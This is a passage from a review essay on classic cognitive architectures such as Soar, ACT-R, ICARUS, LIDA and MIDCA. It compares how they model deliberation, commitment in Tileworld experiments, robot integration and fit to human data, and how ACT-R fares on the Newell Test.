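| Modules communicate through working memory | Yes, through separate stores for beliefs, goals and intentions |
| The agent looks for workable choices, not perfect ones | Yes |
| Perception supplies symbols, and motor control turns symbols into movement | ICARUS takes both for granted and models neither |
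| The agent can gradually learn every kind of long-term knowledge | Skills only, though some variants learn concepts |

Choi found more agreement than disagreement, but some of the claims are easy to satisfy. For example, almost any program that runs on limited hardware will make workable rather than optimal choices. The claim about 50 milliseconds is more informative because measurements could disprove it. The model does exclude subsumption, since Brooks's robots had no shared working memory and hardly any symbols.

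These architectures have related origins, so their agreement does not amount to several independent teams reaching the same answer. Rosenbloom helped to create Soar before he built Sigma, and Soar and ACT-R both grew out of the work on production rules that Newell championed. Choi himself places ICARUS in the same theoretical family. The shared features may have lasted because they work or because each project inherited them.

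Choi then proposed adding four of ICARUS's commitments to the model: concepts kept separate from skills, defined predicates, hierarchical knowledge and goal reasoning. A predicate is a term that describes something or relates things, such as "in-lane". It is defined if it refers to a concept or skill in the agent's long-term memory. Choi loosely compared this requirement to the idea, found in ACT-R's family of architectures, that working memory is the active part of long-term memory. He supported goal reasoning by pointing out that people set goals for themselves.

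He described the four as central to ICARUS but not to other architectures. This is doubtful for goal reasoning, because CLARION has a subsystem that selects goals according to the agent's drives, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos describe a mechanism in another architecture, MIDCA, that adopts new goals as priorities change. The case for defined predicates is less clear for people than for programs. A driver can want to avoid "that odd noise" without a definition of it, but an ICARUS agent could not have that goal until someone supplied the concept.

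### What an unprepared robot would need

An agent can have every feature in the Common Model and still depend on its programmers for everything it knows. *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Thórisson and Helgason, 2012) therefore starts from a hypothetical task that programmers could not fully prepare an agent for. An exploration robot might land on Mars, in the Sahara, in the Amazon jungle or in the deep sea. Its body can survive in all these places, and it has some general knowledge and the goal of exploring, but neither the robot nor its makers know in advance where it will land.

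They worked out what the robot would need step by step. It cannot process everything its sensors detect, so it needs attention. To direct its attention well, it has to predict certain events. Some mistakes, such as driving off a cliff, are irreversible, so it can't learn everything by trial and error and has to reason about what would happen. Many causes are also out of sight, so it must model its surroundings to fill in the gaps.

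From this example they drew four criteria. An autonomous system should keep up with events in *real time*, manage limited *resources* (including energy, memory and time), *learn* from experience, and be capable of *meta-learning*, which means improving the way it learns and controls itself. On their view, an autonomous system has to get better at its job when the job or the surroundings change unexpectedly, so working without supervision isn't enough. A washing machine works unsupervised once someone has started it, and even a car that drove itself from Boston to San Francisco might only be automatic.

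The review covered nine systems, including Soar, ACT-R, CLARION, LIDA and less familiar ones such as Ymir, which Thórisson had designed for fast interaction with people. None combined a broad range of abilities with a general way of learning many skills on its own. Meta-learning was rare in working systems, and few researchers had practical proposals for it. The designers of many architectures had also neglected attention or real-time operation, and Soar's developers had done little work on perception and action for most of its history.

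ICARUS was not among the nine architectures compared, but it would probably have done badly on managing resources. It had slowed down with 30 blocks in view, and a robot in the Amazon would see far more objects.

No existing system comes close to managing the robot's mission, so the example is more useful for identifying what architectures lack than for ranking them. Thórisson and Helgason said they were not offering a hard measure of autonomy. Their criteria also suit their goal of general machine intelligence. A psychologist who uses ACT-R to explain forgetting, for example, has no reason to want the model to redesign its own learning.

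They were especially pessimistic about adding the missing abilities later. Attention and real-time control affect every other part of a system, so they thought adding them to a finished architecture would be extremely difficult, and most likely impossible for very large systems.

### Connecting ICARUS and ACT-R to a robot

In *Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures*, Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn (2013) attempted something close to a side-by-side comparison. They connected ICARUS and ACT-R, in separate versions, to DIARC, an architecture for controlling robots. A cognitive architecture usually works in cycles on distinct objects, explicit goals and single actions, whereas a robot's software has to process continuous streams of laser and camera data and constantly adjust the motors.

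Timing is the hardest part to reconcile. A robot might hit an obstacle while its agent is still reasoning about the best way around it. ACT-R's cycle lasts 50 milliseconds in theory, but the program's actual cycle time depends on how much knowledge it contains.

One option is to have the cognitive architecture control the robot's software. This works for deciding when to pick up a cup but is too slow for catching the cup when it slips. Scheutz and colleagues instead made the cognitive architecture one component of the robot's software. Fast reactions can then run without it, but it may have no information about them and issue commands that conflict with them.

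They built three connections, for perceptions, goals and actions. In the ICARUS version, an encounter with a chair goes like this:

1. ICARUS asks DIARC to watch for obstacles.
2. DIARC detects the chair with its laser and sends ICARUS a short description, which says that there is an obstacle in front.
3. ICARUS infers that the robot can no longer move forward. Being able to do so is one of the agent's goals, so it looks for a skill that would restore it.
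4. It finds one that it can use if the left side is clear, and asks DIARC to stop and turn left.
5. DIARC reports whether the action is in progress, has succeeded or has failed, and ICARUS stores the report as a belief.

The reports let ICARUS wait for a slow action even though it has no sense of time. DIARC can also send ICARUS new goals, such as going to a particular office named in a spoken instruction.

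The ACT-R version needed more adjustment. ACT-R's standard movement buffer represents a person's hands. That would suit a model of someone steering a robot with a joystick, but not a model that serves as the robot's own mind. Scheutz and colleagues added one buffer for driving commands and another for obstacles.

They tested both versions on a wheeled robot, which explored an office without hitting tables, chairs or people and never got stuck. They concluded that the three connections were enough to run a real robot and that neither architecture needed an extra timing mechanism. They also found that a programmer could write the agent's knowledge without dealing with the details of the sensors and motors.

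But they had switched off DIARC's own obstacle avoidance before the test to give ICARUS or ACT-R full control, so the runs didn't show how the system would handle a conflict between a fast reaction and a considered decision, which is the main risk of the arrangement they chose. ICARUS also had little need for its problem solving while wandering round an office. They judged the results by observation and didn't measure whether one version drove better.

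The experiment partly counters Thórisson and Helgason's pessimism by showing that researchers can give an existing architecture vision and movement through a fairly simple connection. Scheutz and colleagues acknowledge that other abilities would require much closer integration. For example, a robot cannot tell from its camera alone whether the mug on the desk is the same one as yesterday, because another mug may look identical. A person might work it out by knowing that the door was locked overnight and nobody else had a key. A robot could do the same only if its memory and reasoning could correct the output of its vision system.

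### Why feature lists mislead

Every architecture in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey has a working memory, but these memories are quite different. In many of the older designs, working memory just records the current situation and goals, with no obvious limit on its size. CHREST, a model of expertise in games such as chess, allows four items. MDB, a robot architecture, allows up to twenty. EPIC removes items after four to nine seconds without use. An agent that forgets after nine seconds will make mistakes that an agent with unlimited memory never makes, yet the survey counts both as having working memory.

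Comparisons of learning have the same problem. Kotseruba and Tsotsos group Soar and Prodigy under explanation-based learning, in which a system turns the explanation of one case into a general rule. Prodigy uses it to learn from successes and also from failures, by proving why a choice could not have worked. Soar's chunking summarises whatever reasoning produced a result in a substate.

A tick can also be out of date. In their survey, Kotseruba and Tsotsos include ICARUS among the architectures that improve their choices through reinforcement learning, but its main version no longer has this feature. Such errors are likely because Kotseruba and Tsotsos assumed that a new version keeps the features of the old one unless they found evidence otherwise.

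Publications also often leave unclear whether an ability belongs to the architecture or to one agent built with it. For example, Soar has no built-in system for interpreting camera images, but Rosie, a robot agent written in Soar, has its own. Kotseruba and Tsotsos therefore credited each architecture with everything its agents had done. The US Institute for Defense Analyses handled this better in its comparison of Soar and ACT-R, which separately marked what is in the core architecture, what someone has demonstrated with an extension, and what further investment might add.

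The choice of which systems to compare is open to dispute. Chong and colleagues compared BDI with Soar and ACT-R, but Laird regards BDI as a framework for building agents rather than a cognitive architecture.

Running the systems on the same tasks would avoid many of these problems. In 2012, Thórisson and Helgason knew of no mature benchmark for this, and each architecture had mostly shown its abilities on its own tasks. Kotseruba and Tsotsos collected more than 900 practical projects, but an architecture's success at flying a simulated fighter is weak evidence of how well it would tutor algebra. Laird compared the designs of Soar and ACT-R without a shared test. The office robot performed the same task under two architectures, but the runs were not scored.

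Even if every architecture were given the same task, some of the credit for a good result might belong to the programmers, as with TacAir-Soar. A fair test would also have to limit what each team could supply in advance or count the hours its programmers spent on the task.

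## How well do these architectures model deliberation?

The architectures model some parts of deliberation in detail, particularly looking ahead and committing to a plan, but a programmer usually supplies the options an agent considers and the standards it uses to judge them.

Wallach and colleagues borrow a test for deliberation from the AI researcher Aaron Sloman. A deliberating agent can represent several possible actions, evaluate them and choose one before performing any of them, which a purely reactive system cannot do. An architecture may select actions continually without passing this test. When ACT-R runs the matching rule with the highest utility, for example, it does not work out what each rule would lead to.

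### The parts of a decision

Imagine a robot taking a parcel to an office at the far end of a building. It has planned a route along the main corridor, but a trolley is in the way. Deliberating about this has seven parts:

1. Noticing that there is a choice. The trolley makes this easy, because the plan has stopped working. A robot is more likely to miss a choice when nothing has gone wrong, such as when someone unlocks a shortcut.
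2. Generating options. The robot could wait, go round by the back corridor, take the lift to another floor, or ask someone to move the trolley.
3. Foreseeing the results. The back corridor might add four minutes, and the lift might be full.
4. Evaluating the results, for instance by comparing a late parcel with a flat battery.
5. Committing to one option, so that other decisions can rely on it.
6. Reconsidering, if someone moves the trolley while the robot is on its way round.
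7. Deciding when to stop thinking. If the robot spends five minutes comparing routes, it might as well have taken the back corridor at once.

These parts rarely happen just once each and in order. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) point out that an agent often learns how best to reach its goal only while carrying out its plan, as when travelling from home to the airport. The robot may not know that the lift is full until the doors open, and then it has to deliberate again.

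*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) compares two forms of evaluation. A symbolic goal, such as having the parcel in room 12, gives the agent a definite end point but doesn't specify how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a crowded lift. A numeric evaluation function, which adds up weighted features of a result, can express that trade-off. Langley describes an architecture that combines the two by attaching functions to goals and using their weighted sum to guide planning.

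### One blocked corridor, seven designs

The architectures differ in which of these parts they handle explicitly:

- Soar detects that its rules do not settle the choice, which is an impasse, and can simulate each route. Programmers supply the rules that propose routes, the knowledge of what each action does, and the standard for a good result.
- ACT-R predicts how long the robot would take to recall another route. Whether it compares routes at all depends on the modeller's rules.
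- ICARUS infers that the way ahead is no longer clear and uses means-ends analysis to find another way to the goal. It relies on the programmer's concepts, and it takes a way that works without comparing several complete plans.
- A BDI agent handles commitment and reconsideration. The other routes come from its plan library, and the designer decides how readily it reconsiders its intentions.
- A subsumption robot steers round the trolley if there is room. If there isn't, it has no way to compare routes unless an engineer has built a layer for that.
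- CLARION combines the advice of explicit rules with learned tendencies, and its drives help to select the goal. The designer supplies the drives and the list of possible actions.
- LIDA models how the trolley wins the competition for the global workspace, and how the agent brings a discussion of the options to an end. The designer supplies the feelings that motivate it and the small programs that raise proposals and objections.

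A built-in mechanism does not guarantee good decisions. Fan and Lan list the control problem that each architecture's main mechanism solves. In BDI, for example, the mechanism prevents goal drift and endless replanning. But Fan and Lan treat the claim that any of these older mechanisms makes an agent more reliable or efficient as a hypothesis to test. Researchers have tested one of the mechanisms, commitment, in a long series of simulations.

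### Bold and cautious agents

*Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) provided a way to study questions such as how often the robot should check whether the back corridor it chose is still best. Tileworld is a simulated grid on which an agent carries tiles to holes and avoids obstacles. While the agent thinks or moves, objects appear and disappear at rates the researcher sets.

*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) uses a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. The experiments showed that commitment can improve an agent's performance.

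Schut and Wooldridge later reran the comparison on a larger scale in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*. They removed the tiles, so the agent only had to visit holes on a grid 20 squares wide, for 10 points each. A hole lasted between 240 and 960 time steps, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps and measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest possible score.

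They varied how long the agent took to make a plan (0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps) and the world's *dynamism*, its pace relative to the agent's, which ranged from 1 to 80. If a dynamism of 28 means that the world takes 28 steps for each of the agent's moves, a hole lasts for roughly 9 to 34 moves. Crossing the grid takes up to 19 moves, so many holes would vanish before the agent reached them.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds, but the cautious agent overtook it at a dynamism of about 28. A bold agent keeps heading for a hole after it has disappeared, and this mistake becomes more common as the world changes faster. When making a plan took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell the most. It made a new plan before every move, so it would have spent about four-fifths of its time planning.

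In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested agents with 14 degrees of commitment in worlds with 11 rates of change, running 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. The *t* statistic, which compares the size of a difference with the scatter between trials, was 1.1 at the slowest rate, 7.0 at a rate of 20 and 0.7 at the fastest rate, 60.

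Pollack explains the pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world, an agent has time to consider every new option, so ignoring some of them saves little. As the world speeds up, unnecessary thinking does more harm, but so does missing an opportunity, since the agent will complete fewer of its tasks anyway. In the fastest world, both agents did badly. She also found that, beyond a certain point, making an agent more committed did not help, and making it less committed did no further harm.

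The two studies probably disagree less than they appear to. Schut and Wooldridge reported the crossover for agents that could plan instantly, while Pollack was studying how agents can reason less when reasoning takes time. Her most committed agent could also reconsider occasionally, when an option looked important enough to override its plan, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent never reconsidered before finishing its plan. The two worlds also had different tasks, so a rate of 20 in one may not match a rate of 20 in the other.

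How often the delivery robot should check its route depends on how often the building changes and how quickly the robot can replan. It should check often if people are constantly moving trolleys and it can find a new route in an instant, but it should usually keep going if replanning is slow.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change cannot choose the right degree of boldness in advance. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to reconsider. They based it on work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat thinking as one more action with a value of its own:

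```
V = B - C
```

The value of deliberating is *V* = *B* − *C*, where *B* is how much better the agent expects its next action to be as a result and *C* is the loss from the delay. The agent deliberates if *V* is positive and otherwise carries on with its plan. *B* is hard to estimate because the agent cannot know what it would conclude without doing the thinking. Russell and Wefald make the estimate manageable by having the agent judge one step of thinking at a time, using statistics from similar situations.

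In the Tileworld, this became a comparison of distances. The agent divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of new holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated, and keeps going if its chosen hole is closer than the result. If the average distance is 10 squares and the agent expects two new holes, the threshold is 5 squares, so it continues toward a hole 4 squares away but reconsiders if the hole is 6 squares away.

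When planning took no time, the adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, the adaptive agent's effectiveness came close to the bold agent's, though it made far fewer moves. Making fewer moves would matter to a robot that runs on a battery, but not to an agent that uses no resources when it moves.

The adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer, although one might expect it to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change while the agent is making a slow plan, so it benefits from looking again sooner. The simplified rule also has no separate term for planning time, which may be part of the reason.

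The classic architectures have given less attention to the trade-off between accuracy and time. Schut and Wooldridge's *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* gives the example of MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections. If a laboratory test took 48 hours, MYCIN could not decide before the result came in, though a doctor often has to treat the patient sooner. According to the same survey, Soar could simulate steps to choose among them but could not trade accuracy for time. The rules that let a Soar agent keep track of time are part of its knowledge, not the architecture.

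LIDA has a built-in way to stop deliberating. It comes from William James, who in 1890 described a decision as a contest among proposals, objections and supporting ideas. Suppose LIDA is controlling the delivery robot, and a proposal to take the lift wins its attention. This starts a timer, and if the timer runs out without an objection or a crisis, the robot will most likely take the lift. An objection, such as the lift being slow at lunchtime, stops and resets the timer. A supporting point or a rival proposal starts it again from the beginning.

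Two ideas could in principle answer each other forever. Wallach and colleagues give LIDA three safeguards against this:

- An idea loses strength each time it wins attention.
- Each restart of the timer allows a little less time.
- A supervising process can decide that the discussion has gone on long enough and simply pick an option. They had not yet implemented this one.

The timer ensures that the agent acts, but it does not estimate whether more thought would improve the choice. As described, decisions about what to drink and about a dangerous route would follow the same procedure. In emergencies, LIDA skips deliberation. If the trolley rolled toward the robot, an alarm mechanism would bypass attention and trigger a stored response, which in humans takes less than about 50 milliseconds.

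### MIDCA and thinking about thinking

*Metacognition* means thinking about one's own thinking. It includes monitoring a train of thought, deciding how much effort to spend on it, and switching to another approach. The adaptive agent has a very simple form of metacognition, since it decides only whether to think more. MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture, can also look for the cause of its reasoning errors.

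MIDCA has two cycles. The first perceives the world, sets goals, plans and acts. The second does something similar, but it perceives a trace of the first cycle's work. The trace alternates between mental states and mental operations, so it might record that the agent had a goal, that it ran its planner, and its mental state afterward. The second cycle also has expectations about reasoning, such as that a plan should result if the agent has a goal and runs its planner.

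With the delivery robot, this might go as follows:

1. The robot marks the main corridor as blocked and runs its planner, which finishes without producing a plan.
2. The second cycle reads the trace, finds a goal and a planning step but no plan, and registers a failure.
3. It looks for an explanation. Perhaps this planner considers only routes on one floor, or perhaps no route to the office exists.
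4. It adopts a goal about its own reasoning, which is to remove the cause of the failure.
5. It responds by switching to a planner that can use the lift, by changing the delivery goal to leaving the parcel at reception, or by acquiring the knowledge it lacks.

A Soar agent can also reason about a failure, but an impasse concerns one decision that the agent cannot currently make. MIDCA can examine a longer stretch of completed reasoning and replace the method that produced it. Fan and Lan regard this as MIDCA's distinctive contribution because the part that monitors the agent can change how it plans and acts, not just report a problem.

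The paper *MIDCA* describes version 1.3 of the architecture and reports experiments on how it generates goals when something surprising happens. The agent may therefore acquire a goal that nobody gave it for that occasion. MIDCA could detect a failure of reasoning before it could deal with one. Only a later version completed the whole second cycle, including explanation, planning a response and learning.

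The adaptive agent's good results are not strong evidence for a system of this kind, because diagnosing a failure is much harder than deciding whether to look again. If MIDCA attributed a failure to the planner when the real fault was an outdated map, it might replace a sound method and fail again. The second cycle also takes time. Wallach and colleagues think that LIDA's developers should finish building its ordinary deliberation before they attempt metacognition.

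### Do people deliberate like this?

Researchers have tested several of these architectures against human data, but the clearest results concern the memory and timing that deliberation depends on. Langley notes that work on CAPS, EPIC and CLARION has emphasised fitting reaction times and error rates, while recent ACT-R research has matched its modules to brain regions.

ACT-R's predictions about how responses slow with delay fit human data, and so does the Tower of Hanoi model in which goals can be forgotten. People may also abandon a commitment because they forget it, whereas a standard BDI agent keeps an intention until it has a reason to drop it.

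The evidence on choice is weaker. In the sugar-factory experiment, two models that explain decisions quite differently both fitted people's choices well, so the fit did not show which was right.

The architectures also settle for an option that is good enough, as Herbert Simon argued people do, but so many programs do this that it is only weak evidence that the architectures deliberate like people.

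LIDA has the most detailed account of a person weighing options, but the evidence its developers cite concerns the length of the cognitive cycle. One test of its account of deliberation would be whether people take longer to decide when more objections occur to them, as they should if each objection resets a timer. That result alone would not favour LIDA, since other theories also predict that objections take time. Wallach and colleagues raise the more specific question of whether a proposal returns to a person's mind directly or because she hears her own inner speech. The answer makes no difference to how LIDA works, and they leave it to experiment.

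The experiments with bold and cautious agents do not show how well these architectures model human deliberation. Pollack, and Schut and Wooldridge, compared programs only with one another, by the points they scored.

### Where the options come from

In most experiments in this field, a designer does much of the deliberating before the agent starts. Schut and Wooldridge's agent chose among holes of equal value, and they told it how often new ones would appear. They acknowledge that knowing this rate is a demanding assumption and propose that a future agent learn it.

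Pollack found that the original Tileworld gave an agent little to deliberate about, because the agent's only main goal was to fill holes and how it filled them did not affect its score. She and her colleagues added fuel, stockpiles of tiles and extra points for matching a tile's shape to its hole. An agent that carried more tiles used more fuel. These changes created trade-offs, but the researchers still decided what the agent could do and what each result was worth.

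The delivery robot has the same limitation. It can combine familiar actions into a route that no programmer wrote down. But if nobody has represented asking a person for help as an option, the robot will not find it by searching longer, committing more carefully or using a better timer.

The robot may also fail to infer what its situation implies. If there is a bucket next to the trolley, a person might guess that a cleaner is nearby and will soon move it. Langley says traditional architectures have difficulty with this kind of inference because they normally require all of a rule's conditions to match, while understanding a situation often requires plausible assumptions about what is missing. His example is an employee who wants a raise and tells his boss that he knows where she went when she told her husband she was working late. To understand the story, a reader has to infer what each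 of them believes and wants.

Goal-reasoning researchers reply that an agent need not be given every goal. CLARION and ICARUS already let an agent's goals change with its situation, and MIDCA can form a new goal in response to a surprise. This reduces the designer's role, especially in situations the designer did not foresee in detail. But each agent still needs some knowledge of what counts as a problem. For example, a robot that treats a blocked corridor as a surprise might ignore a leaking parcel.

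Another reply is that a person can add options by instruction after the designers have finished. Rosie, the robot agent written in Soar, can learn new tasks this way. People also learn much of what they can do from others, so depending on others for options is not in itself a defect. An instructor could tell the delivery robot that people will usually move a trolley if asked. She would also have to teach it how to weigh interrupting someone's work against delivering a parcel late, or provide rewards from which it could learn this.

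## How general have the classic architectures proved in practice?

Programmers have used the classic architectures for many tasks, from flying simulated fighter planes to learning English verbs, but they have usually supplied new knowledge and built a separate agent for each one. The architectures have done better as explanations of human behaviour, at least in the case of ACT-R, whose best results concern how long people take to do things. They have made the least progress on taking up an unfamiliar task, as a human volunteer does after reading a page of instructions.

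### Range of tasks

In 1997, Soar agents flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War, a continuous 48-hour military exercise. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that the agents' program, TacAir-Soar, could carry out most of the missions the US military flies in such aircraft. It kept track of the situation, coordinated with people and other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in flight. The researchers describe the innovation as mainly one of scale and integration. That is a fair claim for an architecture, which is supposed to make many abilities work together.

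Development of TacAir-Soar began in 1992, five years before the exercise, and its agents' knowledge grew to just over 8,000 rules. Helicopter pilots were modeled in a separate program, RWA-Soar. The Soar architecture could therefore support both airplane and helicopter pilots, but a TacAir-Soar agent would have needed new rules even to solve the water-jug puzzle in Soar's tutorial.

ICARUS agents have handled a wider mix of tasks, but on a much smaller scale. They have stacked blocks, played FreeCell, driven and delivered packages in a simulated city, and steered a real robot around an office. Langley also cites an agent for a first-person shooter game. Even the package-delivery agent had only 111 concepts and skills, a small fraction of the number of rules in TacAir-Soar, though a skill can contain more than a rule does.

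ACT-R models have driven simulated cars, handled air traffic and controlled simulated power plants. Most pursued a single goal, and work on interruptions was only beginning, according to a 2003 review by John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, two of ACT-R's developers. Air traffic controllers normally have to break off one task to deal with another, so a simulation without interruptions is easier than the real job.

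Robo-Soar controlled a robot in 1991, and ACT-R/E, a version of ACT-R, later controlled robots that carried out joint tasks with people. Langley notes that ACT-R/E, like TacAir-Soar, built at least limited models of what others believed and wanted.

### Learning a new task

Rosie, a Soar robot agent that people can teach in language, comes closest to the volunteer who works from a page of instructions. An agent like this should be judged by how many instructions it needs for a new task, and whether it needs fewer for a similar task afterwards. If every task takes as much explanation as the last, the instructor is effectively programming the agent in English.

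People don't learn everything from instructions, either. The ACT-R researcher Niels Taatgen points out that people can do some complex tasks almost at once but need training for others. He thinks a theory should predict which tasks need training, which is harder than building a model that eventually learns both kinds.

Most ACT-R work on learning concerns training. Anderson and Lebiere report that models learned arithmetic, backgammon and the English past tense from about as many examples as people get. Taatgen's past-tense model shows how this works. Children often say "gave" correctly at first, then start saying "gived", and only later return to "gave". In the model, this happens as follows:

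1. The model starts with two strategies. It can try to recall the past tense of "give", or it can recall another verb, such as "live" and "lived", and copy the pattern.
2. Production compilation turns repeated copying into a general rule that adds "-ed".
3. The rule's utility rises as it proves widely applicable. The model begins to use it on irregular verbs too, and the errors appear fairly suddenly.
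4. Meanwhile, the model keeps hearing "gave", so the activation of that form increases. Recall gradually wins back the irregular verbs, and the errors fade slowly.

Nobody corrects the model's mistakes, and it receives verbs about as often as children hear them. In the model, a rare exception would have too little activation to be recalled, which could explain why irregular verbs tend to be common. The claim that irregular forms survive because they are easier to say is a weaker part of the explanation. ACT-R had no theory of speech production, so Taatgen had to assume how much effort each form takes.

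Unlike most of the agents above, the model learned the rule itself, but a modeller had already set up the task and supplied the two strategies. Someone would also have had to prepare the model for backgammon before it could learn that game.

### Predicting what people do

Anderson and colleagues illustrate ACT-R's timing assumptions with an experiment by Schumacher and colleagues. Volunteers practised two simple tasks separately and then did them together. In one, they responded by hand to something shown on the left, in the middle or on the right. In the other, they responded aloud to a low, middle or high tone.

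| Task | Average time alone | Average time together | Cost of doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, by hand | 279 ms | 283 ms | 4 ms |
| Tone, by voice | 445 ms | 456 ms | 11 ms |

These results seem hard to explain in ACT-R, where one task has to wait if two need a rule at the same moment. Michael Byrne and Anderson built a model in which this rarely happens. It detects the position in 50 milliseconds and spends another 50 on the rule that requests the hand movement. The movement module then works by itself. The tone takes longer to detect, so by the time its rule can fire, the first rule has finished. The model is still very slightly slower when it does both tasks together, because its timings vary from trial to trial.

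Byrne and Anderson used ACT-R's standard time for a rule, 50 milliseconds, rather than choosing a figure to suit this experiment. Soar and EPIC use a similar figure for their shortest cycle. ACT-R's developers also took much of its treatment of perception and movement from EPIC. The modeller still has to write the rules, but a task this simple needs only one rule for each response, which leaves little room for adjustment.

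The good match is not strong evidence for a bottleneck, though. EPIC fires its rules in parallel, so it can explain a negligible slowdown more easily than ACT-R can. Mental arithmetic is a better test because it keeps the rules and memory busy. ACT-R takes longer to add and multiply two numbers at the same time than to do either alone, and Anderson and Lebiere say that people appear to have the same limitation.

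ACT-R also fixes in advance the time it takes to shift visual attention to an object and identify it, at 185 milliseconds. If a person has to examine objects one at a time to find a target among ten, she will examine 5.5 on average, which takes about 1.0 second. With twenty objects, the average rises to 10.5 and the time to about 1.9 seconds. But if the target is the only green object among blue ones, ACT-R can request the location of something green directly, so the number of blue objects doesn't affect the search time. People also find such targets quickly.

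But a modeller can also write rules that use some of the objects' features to skip unlikely objects, and this search takes less than 185 milliseconds per object. The time per shift is fixed, but the number of shifts depends on the strategy. This is a smaller version of Newell's problem with the dots.

Anderson and colleagues also link parts of ACT-R to brain regions. They match the goal buffer to one region at the front of the brain, the retrieval buffer to another nearby, and rule selection to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Anderson and Lebiere say that imaging studies have confirmed some of these links, but they consider ACT-R's account of the brain one of its weaker areas.

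### The Newell Test

That judgement comes from a test that Anderson and Lebiere proposed in 2003. Newell had twice published a list of 13 things that a theory of the human mind should explain, hoping to stop researchers from focusing on one and neglecting the rest. Anderson and Lebiere reduced the lists to 12 criteria and gave the name *Newell Test* to an evaluation that uses all 12. They applied it to ACT-R and to *classical connectionism*, the neural-network tradition of the 1980s, which explained behaviour through simple units joined by links that change with experience.

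| Criterion | What a theory has to show | ACT-R | Connectionism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | It can in principle compute anything, but makes mistakes | Better | Mixed |
| Real-time performance | It can respond as fast as people do | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | What it does is useful in the real world | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | It still works as its knowledge grows | Mixed | Worse |
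| Dynamic behaviour | It copes with a changing environment | Better | Mixed |
| Knowledge integration | It can infer, generalise and draw analogies | Mixed | Worse |
| Natural language | It could take a language test | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | It explains what awareness is for | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | It covers the main kinds of human learning | Better | Better |
| Development | It explains how children's thinking changes | Worse | Better |
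| Evolution | It relates to how the mind evolved | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Its parts correspond to parts of the brain | Worse | Best |

The grades compare each theory's result on one criterion with its own results on the others. Each theory received one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". A theory that failed everything would still get four "better" grades, and the table cannot show whether ACT-R handles learning as well as connectionism does. Anderson and Lebiere first planned to give ACT-R letter grades. Reviewers persuaded them to add a second theory, and they then thought it wrong to grade their own work in competition with someone else's. They wanted the grades to show where each theory needed work.

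Used that way, the test is quite informative about ACT-R. ACT-R got a "mixed" grade for vast knowledge, for example, because no model of human performance had come near a human-sized store of facts. One researcher had loaded more than 400,000 items from a dictionary-like database into ACT-R, but had not yet analysed how well the system worked with them. For language, it was unclear whether ACT-R could understand sentences as fast as people do when every rule takes 50 milliseconds. If it can't, that rule time accounts for both its best grade and one of its worst.

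The connectionist grades depend on which networks count. Ron Sun, the designer of CLARION, objected that Anderson and Lebiere had picked the narrowest version, from the mid-1980s. When those networks learn something new, they can overwrite what they already know. Sun argued that giving different subtasks to different networks can prevent this, especially if symbolic methods help divide up the work. He thought such hybrid systems deserved higher grades for knowledge and speed. He had built one himself, but his point about the definition is sound. The grades also date from 2003, long before large language models, so they don't reflect what neural networks can do with language now.

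The philosopher Joseph Agassi made the more basic complaint that researchers did not know enough about language or learning to judge whether any theory had captured them. His complaint is weaker for response times, which anyone can check, and strongest for development and evolution, for which Anderson and Lebiere admit they found no satisfactory measure.

### Abilities that few researchers worked on

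Fourteen years later, Langley found steady progress in procedural learning and in adding memories for facts and past events. He also listed abilities that the field had largely neglected, including understanding a story and thinking about one's own thinking, which are discussed above.

Another gap is in forming new categories. Most architectures learn by combining symbols they already have into new rules for action. A person who meets a new kind of animal also forms an idea of what it is, and can later use that idea for many purposes. One extended version of ICARUS could define new terms, but Langley thinks the field needs much more work of this kind.

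Creative problem solving can require changing how the problem is described. In the mutilated checkerboard puzzle, two opposite corner squares are missing, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the other 62. Searching through arrangements could take a very long time. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the answer is no. An architecture that searches well has no advantage here unless it can also represent the problem in terms of colour. Langley mentions a few attempts to model sudden insight, including one with CLARION, that relied on changes in what the agent could recall.

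Langley also includes emotion and personality. Herbert Simon argued in 1967 that emotions help control what a person attends to. Every architecture needs some way to control attention, but few include emotions, and Soar is only a partial exception. Langley suggests that a personality might consist of settings, such as how persistently an agent pursues a goal, or of rules about when to adopt goals like helping someone in need or getting rich.

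Langley leaves open how many of these abilities need new architectural mechanisms and how many need only new knowledge. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) are more confident. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, they argue that four decades of research on architectures have already characterised the mechanisms of human-like thought, and that the problem is that people now trying to build artificial general intelligence do not consult this work. They may be right about the neglect, but Langley's list suggests that some of the mechanisms are still missing, and they report no working system of their own that would settle the matter.

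### Who supplied the competence?

The most obvious objection to this record is that people wrote most of what the agents knew, including TacAir-Soar's rules and the concepts that ICARUS's learning depends on.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that a current AI system's high test score may reflect its capacity or simply what it met in training, and that it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. TacAir-Soar's two days in the air are ambiguous in the same way.

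People also get much of their knowledge from others. Defenders of the architectures can add that the agents could have learned more than they did. Anderson and Lebiere stress that every part of an ACT-R model is learnable, including its facts, its rules and the numbers attached to them. Langley counts learning procedures among the field's clear successes.

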